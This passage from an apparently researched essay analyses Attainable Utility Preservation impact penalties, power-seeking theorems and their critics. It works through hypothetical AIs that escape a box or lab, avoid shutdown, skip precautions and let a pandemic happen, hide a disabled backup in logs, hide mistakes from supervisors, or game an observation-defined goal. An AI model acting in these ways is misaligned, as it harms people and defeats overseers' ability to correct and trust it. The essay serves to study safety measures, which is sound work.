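But the pandemic would also kill the people who might have switched the AI off, which would increase its AU. The invented numbers below show the combined effect for a single auxiliary goal, with $\lambda = 1$. The AI's AU is 10 if it has all its supplies and nobody interferes, and a 20% chance of shutdown reduces that to 8.

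| The AI's situation | AU without the pandemic | AU after it | Two-sided penalty | Increase-only penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs nothing from people, who would never switch it off | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Can't run without people, who would never switch it off | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Needs nothing from people, who have a 20% chance of switching it off | 8 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Loses a fifth of its ability without people, who have a 20% chance of switching it off | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

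In the last row, the loss of supplies exactly cancels the gain from no longer facing shutdown. Varied auxiliary goals help with this. Suppose half the goals depend heavily on supplies and lose 40% of their AU without them, while the other half lose nothing. AU falls from 8 to 6 for the first half and rises from 8 to 10 for the rest. The average AU is still 8, but the average absolute change is 2, so the AI incurs a penalty.

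A two-sided penalty with varied goals would therefore probably register the pandemic if the AI depended on human infrastructure. This is a considerable advantage over agent-reward AUP. However, the size of the penalty depends on how soon the loss would affect the AI. For a goal that gives a steady reward, losing everything after $n$ steps removes a share $\gamma^n$ of the AU. If supplies ran out 60 days after the escape and the discount factor were 0.996, the AI would lose 79% of its AU with steps of one day, but only 0.3% with steps of one hour.

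Accidents are also uncertain, and AUP averages over the outcomes an agent expects. Suppose each experiment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a pandemic that would leave the AI unable to do anything. The expected loss is 0.01% of its AU. If reading a textbook raises its AU by 1%, reading it incurs a hundred times the penalty of running the experiment. Yet a thousand experiments would carry nearly a 10% chance of a pandemic. And if the AI doesn't know that the virus can escape, it expects no loss and incurs no penalty. Measuring people's AU directly wouldn't help there, because the AI would fail to predict their loss too.

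The AI might also stop depending on people. If its electricity supply has a 1% chance of failing, backup generators might raise its AU from 9.9 to 10, for a penalty of 0.1. With generators, robots and a large enough stock of parts, it could operate as before without anyone outside the laboratory. The penalty for the pandemic would then fall from about 10 to zero. The AI wouldn't have to plan any of this, since the designers might install the generators themselves.

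### Accident, intent and indifference

Turner's conjecture does not rule out accidents, because it concerns the pressure that makes catastrophic policies optimal. In the virus example, no such pressure favors the escape, since the AI would receive just as much reward if the virus stayed in its flask.

Rohin Shah similarly thought researchers should mainly try to prevent an AI from intentionally causing a catastrophe, rather than try to guarantee that it never makes an accidental mistake. He liked the CCC partly because it made this intuition more precise. The priority makes sense because an AI trying to cause harm will look for ways around each safeguard, while an AI trying to prevent accidents, such as a leaking flask, should get better at preventing them as it becomes more capable.

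However, an AI can foresee harm and allow it without intending it. Suppose the AI knows that a virus will escape and cause a pandemic unless it spends an hour a day sterilising waste. Sterilising earns it no reward, so the best policy for its reward skips the hour and designs about 4% more viruses. The AI therefore has an incentive to allow the pandemic. It gains no power in the ordinary sense, just as a factory gains none by dumping its waste in a river. Agent-reward AUP exempts reward that the agent collects immediately, so it doesn't penalise the extra designs.

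A defender of the CCC could reply that time is a resource, so saving an hour is a small act of power-seeking. That reply makes the conjecture much less informative, because every efficient action would then count as power-seeking. Turner wrote that agents don't seem to have much incentive to harm us badly unless they are seeking power. But an agent that places no value on people needs only a weak incentive to harm them, such as saving an hour a day.

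The AI would have a better reason to sterilise its waste if people could switch it off for being careless. The threat of being switched off protects people from small leaks, after which somebody investigates and traces the virus to its source, but it protects them much less from the first leak that kills the investigators.

### What the penalty leaves attractive

Even if the CCC is true, it doesn't follow that an AUP agent is safe. The conjecture describes the best policies for an agent's original reward, whereas an AUP agent maximises that reward minus a penalty, which can have a different best policy.

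Suppose the virus-designing AI has three plans. Seizing every laboratory in the world is worth 100 to it, working carelessly in its own laboratory is worth 24, and working carefully there is worth 23. Without a penalty, it seizes the laboratories, so the catastrophe comes from power-seeking, as the conjecture predicts. A penalty of 90 for seizing them reduces the value of that plan to 10. The AI then works carelessly in its own laboratory, and the virus escapes anyway.

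Even strong evidence that catastrophes tend to come from power-seeking is therefore not evidence that an agent will be safe once a penalty removes its incentive to seek power.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The mathematical support for the CCC comes from theorems about optimal policies in Markov decision processes. Turner and colleagues proved that certain symmetries in an environment are enough to make optimal policies tend to seek power. To compare two states $s$ and $s'$, they look at the patterns of future states that an agent could produce from each. Suppose that swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every pattern available from $s'$ into one available from $s$. Then $s$ offers at least as many options, and for every discount factor

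$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)\;\geq_{\text{most}}\;\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s',\gamma)$$

"Most" is defined by shuffling, in every possible way, which state receives which reward. For any distribution over finitely many reward functions, at least as many of the shuffled versions give $s$ more POWER than $s'$ as give $s'$ more POWER than $s$. A related theorem shows that, under certain conditions, moving towards the larger set of options also tends to be optimal.

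For example, suppose an agent can settle permanently in any of five states, one of which is shutdown. If each state has a different reward, shutdown has the highest reward in a fifth of the possible orderings. An agent that cares enough about the future therefore avoids shutdown in the other four-fifths.

The theorems concern what most reward functions favour, but their model contains no people whose abilities could fall. Turner and colleagues conjectured by extrapolation, but did not prove, that far-sighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. The theorems also don't cover harm done by agents that gain no power, so they can't support the inference that an agent that doesn't seek power won't cause a catastrophe.

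The AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned whether optimal policies are worth studying. He argued that the best policy for anything like the real world would be absurdly complex and need infinite computing power, so studying it would teach us little about systems that somebody might train. Turner disagreed at the time but has since written that Ngo was right, and he now points readers of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* to later work that moved away from optimal policies.

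### What critics say is still missing

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that discussions of the subject often run together:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

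Thorstad argues that the case for AI catastrophe needs the last claim, while the usual arguments support only weaker ones. For example, money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people. He thinks a theorem about avoiding shutdown mainly explains why an AI already intent on disempowering people would be hard to stop, and doesn't explain why it would want to disempower them.

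He also questions the theorems' reliance on counting states. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent only counts sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. Either adding Dreamland is an easy way to make AI systems harmless, or a sensible agent would treat all its states as much the same, in which case counting states is a poor guide to what the agent would do.

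The example is also awkward for AUP. Suppose an agent can settle in any of four ordinary states or 99 Dreamland states, and each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. When the agent enters Dreamland for good, it gives up all its influence over the outside world, but for a discount factor close to 1, its POWER falls only from about 0.9904 to 0.99. A penalty based on random rewards would therefore be very small.

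Thorstad's last objection is that we can't infer how likely training is to produce a harmful reward function by counting the harmful ones that shuffling rewards creates. Somebody who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could, in the mathematical sense, have had those values the other way round. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more arrangements that favour crime, but it doesn't make this person any more likely to have become a criminal. In his earlier paper, Thorstad made the related complaint that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design the system.

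Thorstad argues that designers can do better than chance, citing the language model GPT-4o, which said it would not give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. This answer shows that the model recognises the moral problem, but it is much weaker evidence about how an agent built on such a model would act. Thorstad himself distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation.

Thorstad's objections mostly concern whether unaligned AI systems would be catastrophic. If he is right, people have less need of AUP, but it doesn't follow that the remaining catastrophes would happen without the AI gaining power. He also cites an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that is more troubling for an increase-only penalty. Gallow argues that disempowering humans might close off some of an AI's own options, for instance by leaving it with fewer agents to interact with. People and the AI would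 then lose abilities together, and agent-reward AUP doesn't penalise the AI's losses.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the idea of convergence. He defines power by the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. If a new position widens that range in every direction, any agent that maximises expected utility and isn't indifferent between all outcomes will prefer it. But most real choices involve trade-offs, and he proves that some positions can't be ranked by power unless we know more about the agent's goals.

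His proof compares two such positions. With ten possible outcomes, the first lets an agent rule out any one of them and makes the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, with the rest at about 8% each. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome does better in the first position, where it can rule that outcome out. An agent that wants only one outcome does better in the second, where it can give that outcome a 25% chance rather than 11%. If an AUP agent moved from the first position to the second, an increase-only penalty would therefore apply if the designers had chosen an auxiliary goal of reaching one outcome, but not if they had chosen a goal of avoiding one.

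Tarsney expects convergence to be a better guide when an AI has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which is close to the case that worried Turner. But he points out that one agent can have power without reducing anyone else's. If several friends ordering a pizza would all go along with whatever anyone suggested, each of them has complete power over the toppings. He thinks that agents who want different things and won't defer to each other probably do compete for power, at least in part. He leaves open when an agent would have reason to disempower others, and the CCC depends on the answer.

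### Losing influence slowly

The catastrophes described so far were each caused by a single AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their societies "without any coordinated power-seeking". Economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. If AI did most of the work, workers would earn less and have less influence over what the economy produced.

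The changes would also reinforce each other. A state that depended on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, while the companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to lose out to firms that give AI more control. They conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions wouldn't be enough to prevent the loss.

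In the milder version of the scenario, people stay wealthy but lose their share of economic influence. A person's attainable utility (AU) for taking a holiday might rise while her AU for changing what her society does falls to almost nothing. In the worse version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs.

Kulveit and colleagues wrote about societies rather than impact penalties, so the application to AUP here is inferred. Suppose 1,000 AI systems each take over a thousandth of the work people used to do, and people's average AU falls from 10 to 1. Each system then causes a loss of 0.009. An AI accounting system that takes on one more client can do roughly what it could do before, so its own AU hardly changes and its penalty is close to zero. The stepwise baseline then resets to a world in which people have slightly less influence.

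Measuring people's AU directly wouldn't solve this problem. A penalty of 0.009 is unlikely to outweigh the reward for useful work, and even that figure may be too high, because if a rival system would have taken the client anyway, doing nothing leaves people no better off and the measured loss is zero. The failure comes from judging one agent's actions one at a time, whichever party's AU the designers measure. Somebody would have to add up the effects of all the systems, and Kulveit and colleagues call for research into estimating how disempowered people have become.

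AUP might slow part of the process. If a company offered an AI control of its whole budget, accepting would greatly increase what the AI could do, so an AUP agent might refuse. But if a manager transferred control without waiting for an answer, the AI would gain the same abilities by doing nothing and incur no penalty. A company whose AI kept refusing authority would also be at a disadvantage against competitors whose AIs accepted it, and might replace its AI with one that had no penalty.

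## How unequal capabilities distort the measure

An action that harms a person may also lower the agent's attainable utility (AU), but by much less. AUP then penalises the action in proportion to the agent's loss, not the person's. Turner (2019), in *Deducing Impact*, pointed out that a traffic jam is a big deal to commuters who are already late and hardly matters to anyone else. In his example of a flooded forest, the deer and the fish may both have the goal of staying alive there, but the flood lowers the deer's AU and raises the fish's because only the fish can live underwater.

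An event's effect on a party depends on that party's capabilities, goals, position and knowledge. Designers can do something about goals, since they choose the agent's auxiliary goals and could in principle include the person's own. But the agent would still calculate its AU for those goals using its own abilities, position and information.

Another of Turner's examples shows that the mismatch can arise whether the agent is weaker or stronger than people. Settlers get no benefit from ore in the hills until they have equipment that can reach it. If an agent collapsed a working mine, the miners could lose their living. An agent with no mining tools has an AU of zero for mining whether the mine is open or collapsed, so that AU wouldn't change. An agent that could dig a new shaft in an afternoon would lose only an afternoon's mining.

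### A vase that only the agent can repair

Suppose a goal gives 1 point for every step on which a vase is intact, with a discount factor of 0.9. While the vase is intact, the AU for this goal is $1/(1-0.9)=10$ for both the agent and its owner. Then the agent breaks the vase. It could restore the vase in two steps, so its AU is $0.9^2\times10=8.1$. The owner can't repair the vase and the agent won't do it for her, so her AU is 0. The penalty therefore measures a loss of 1.9 when the owner has lost 10.

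The owner would keep an AU of 8.1 as well if the agent always repaired the vase when asked, and 4.05 if it agreed half the time. The agent's AU would be 8.1 in every case.

An agent that needs $k$ steps to repair the vase loses a share $1-\gamma^k$ of its AU:

| Agent's repair time | Share of AU lost, $\gamma=0.9$ | Share of AU lost, $\gamma=0.996$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 19% | 0.8% |
| 20 steps | 88% | 7.7% |
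| Can't repair it | 100% | 100% |

The owner loses 100% in every row. With the AUP gridworlds' discount factor of 0.996, her proportional loss is about 125 times that of an agent that can repair the vase in two steps. An upgrade that cut the agent's repair time from 20 steps to 2 would cut the penalty to about a tenth, although breaking the vase would be just as bad for the owner.

### Gains that look small to a powerful agent

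Gains in AU can be misleading too. Diminishing returns would explain Turner's suspicion that a powerful agent's last small gains are the dangerous ones. Suppose an agent that holds a share $x$ of the world's resources has an AU of $x/(x+0.01)$, and people's AU equals the share left for them:

| Agent's share of resources | Agent's AU | People's AU |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 9% | 0.90 | 0.91 |
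| 99% | 0.99 | 0.01 |

When the agent's share goes from 1% to 9%, its AU rises by 0.40 and people's falls by 0.08. When its share goes from 9% to 99%, its AU rises by 0.09 and people's falls by 0.90. A penalty on the plain difference in the agent's AU would therefore be more than four times as large for the first change, even though that change does less than a tenth as much harm. The numbers are invented, but something similar happens whenever the agent's AU levels off while people still need what it is taking.

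Confinement raises the same difficulty. Researchers have long discussed "boxing" an AI, or isolating it from the outside world. Turner took the main lesson of that discussion to be that a box barely lowers a superintelligence's AU, presumably because the AI would find a way out. He asked whether anything short of shutdown would significantly change such an agent's power. If its AU were 0.98 in the box and 0.99 outside, escaping would raise it by only 0.01, though the escape could matter enormously to everyone else.

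Turner's rescaled formula divides the gain by what the agent loses by waiting. This raises the penalty for escaping to the full $\lambda$ if escaping is the agent's best move and earns no immediate reward, and if $\gamma$ is close to 1. But under the same assumptions, both changes in the resource example also get the full $\lambda$, so the formula penalizes taking nearly everything no more than taking a modest share.

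### What a fixed penalty weight requires

Equal penalties aren't enough, because designers want a value of $\lambda$ at which the agent does something useful and nothing catastrophic. TurnTrout (2020), in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, worked out when an agent would switch from one plan to another. Let $u_1$ and $I_1$ be the task utility and impact of a modest plan, and $u_2$ and $I_2$ those of a more ambitious plan with more of both. The agent prefers the ambitious plan when

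$$\lambda<\frac{u_2-u_1}{I_2-I_1}$$

Suppose a harmless plan has a utility of 0.4 and an impact of 1, a catastrophic plan has a utility of 1, and doing nothing has a utility and an impact of 0. The range of safe and useful weights depends on how much impact the measure assigns to the catastrophe:

| Impact of the catastrophic plan | Weights at which the agent chooses the harmless plan |
|---|---|
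| 10 | 0.067 to 0.4 |
| 7 | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| 2.5 or less | none |

With the tenfold gap that Turner suggested, designers who lower $\lambda$ gradually can stop well before the catastrophic plan becomes worthwhile. With a threefold gap, they have to notice that the harmless plan is good enough before $\lambda$ has fallen by a quarter. If the gap is smaller than 2.5, the catastrophic plan becomes worthwhile before the harmless one does, so no fixed $\lambda$ allows the harmless plan while ruling out the catastrophic one.

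Donald Hobson, a reader of the post, preferred a strict limit on impact because he worried about a plan with enormous impact and even greater utility, which might involve taking over the universe. Turner replied that utility in his setting can't exceed 1, and that an agent meeting his condition would be fine. In some rows of the table, a strict limit would do better than a weight, since a limit of 2 would rule out a catastrophe with an impact of 2.5 and allow the harmless plan. But a limit fails if the catastrophe's measured impact is lower than the harmless plan's, as it was in the resource example using the plain difference.

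If the agent could undo the damage fairly quickly and $\gamma$ is close to 1, the agent's loss is roughly proportional to its repair time. For the tenfold condition to hold, the agent must therefore need about ten times as long to undo a catastrophe as to undo the most disruptive plan that its designers would welcome.

Suppose the plan is a kitchen renovation, which the agent could reverse in a day. The catastrophe is the destruction of a country's power grid, which the agent could rebuild in a week but people would need ten years to replace. The penalty for the catastrophe is about 7 times the penalty for the renovation, although people would take 3,650 times as long to rebuild the grid as the agent would to restore the kitchen. If the agent learned to rebuild the grid in two days but became no faster at restoring kitchens, the ratio would fall to 2, and no weight in the example above would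 be both safe and useful.

An agent might instead become ten times faster at everything. The gap would stay the same, but every penalty would shrink to about a tenth of its size, and a penalty weight that had been safe might now be far too low. TurnTrout warned that the safety margin is only relative, so designers need a unit of impact to start from, such as the impact of making one paperclip. Recalculating that unit as the agent improves would help with a uniform speed-up, but not if the agent got better at recovering from catastrophes than at undoing ordinary work.

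A condition on the ratio of penalties is therefore also a condition on the agent's abilities. Designers would have to check it again whenever those abilities changed, and testing a weaker version of the agent wouldn't show that a stronger one meets it.

### When the agent knows what people don't

An agent calculates its AU from its own beliefs, so AUP can register the agent's own loss of knowledge. Klassen and colleagues imagine a robot that clears a table by throwing things over its shoulder and no longer knows exactly where they are. Its AU for fetching those things falls. But if the robot puts the plates away neatly in a new cupboard while its owner is out, its AU for fetching them stays high, even though the owner doesn't know where they are.

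Klassen and colleagues call both of these epistemic side effects, meaning changes to someone's knowledge or beliefs that the agent's objective didn't specify. An agent can cause them without saying anything, because people draw conclusions from what they see it do and keep believing things that it has made false.

Defining a goal by what the agent observes can also hide a loss. One of Turner's readers imagined an agent that wants to beat a particular person at a game played on a screen. Before the game, the agent permanently replaces him with a simple program, but the screen still shows his name. The agent can no longer beat him, yet the reader argued that AUP's 2018 penalty wouldn't register this loss, because the agent could still see a sequence of screens that looked like a victory.

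To protect people's knowledge, Klassen and colleagues adapted the bonus from *Be Considerate*, which rewards an agent for what others can obtain after it finishes. The bonus for ending in state $s'$ becomes

$$\gamma\,\alpha_2\,\mathbb{E}_{V\sim P}\big[V(h,s')\big]$$

where $h$ is what the human has observed. The human decides what to do on the basis of $h$, but the outcome depends on the actual state $s'$. If a robot moves the plates unseen, $s'$ changes and $h$ doesn't.

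Klassen and colleagues tested this in a simulated kitchen. The robot cooks with utensils from one cupboard and dishes from another, then leaves. The human arrives afterwards and can't see inside closed cupboards. The table gives the human's extra cost under three rewards for the robot.

| The human's situation | Task reward only | Bonus assumes the human sees everything | Bonus uses what the human has seen |
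|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the dishes | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Wants the utensils | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wants the dishes, but checks only one cupboard | can't finish | 0 | 0 |
| Relies on a sign to know the floor is wet | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Could find expired food if a cupboard is left open | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The middle column is evidence that measuring the human's ability isn't enough. The robot considers the human there, but it still knocks over the wet-floor sign because a person who could see everything wouldn't need one. With the third reward, it loses 2 points by going around the sign and 4 points by putting the utensils and dishes back where the human expects them.

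The experiments didn't include AUP. An AUP robot would probably register little change when the sign fell, since it would still know that the floor was wet. The researchers also wrote the possible human policies by hand, so the results show that a model of people's knowledge can help but don't show that a robot could learn one.

The expired food example shows why designers can't just tell the agent to keep people well informed. The human learns something true, that there is food in the cupboard, and gets sick because they can't tell it has expired. Penalising every change in people's beliefs wouldn't work either, because when the world changes, people's beliefs usually should change too.

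### Modelling somebody less capable

*Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, an earlier workshop version by Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, suggests how the robot might estimate people's value functions. The robot could sample possible human goals, learn a policy for each by simulating the human, and estimate how well that policy would do. This method requires the robot to know what the human can observe, and assumes that both have equivalent actions available.

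A direct measure that assumes people can take actions equivalent to the agent's has the vase problem again. The simulated owner could restore the vase in two steps, so the robot would estimate her loss at 1.9 instead of 10. In this case, the direct measure is no better than AUP. The 2023 version suggests learning about people from their behaviour instead, which might show that the owner never repairs vases.

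People also reason less well than many models of belief assume. Klassen and colleagues note that classical epistemic logic treats people as believing everything that follows from their beliefs, whereas real people miss inferences, contradict themselves and forget. Suppose an agent gives its owner ten thousand pages of logs that, taken together, imply it has disabled a backup. On the classical model, if she believes the logs, she believes the backup is off, even if she hasn't worked it out. Klassen and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently advanced language model might predict more realistically what people would believe.

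This gap in understanding could also affect whole institutions. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes possible "Archivists", AI agents that reorganise stored knowledge and so influence what humans can still access and read. If an agent converted a hospital's records into a format that only software could read, its own AU for finding a patient's history might stay the same or rise slightly, while a doctor's could fall to zero if the agent refused to translate.

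*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* also warns that humans' critical review of AI agents could become obsolete. That would weaken AUP's two-sided penalty, which discourages an agent from hiding a serious mistake only if its supervisors might otherwise have noticed the mistake and switched the agent off.
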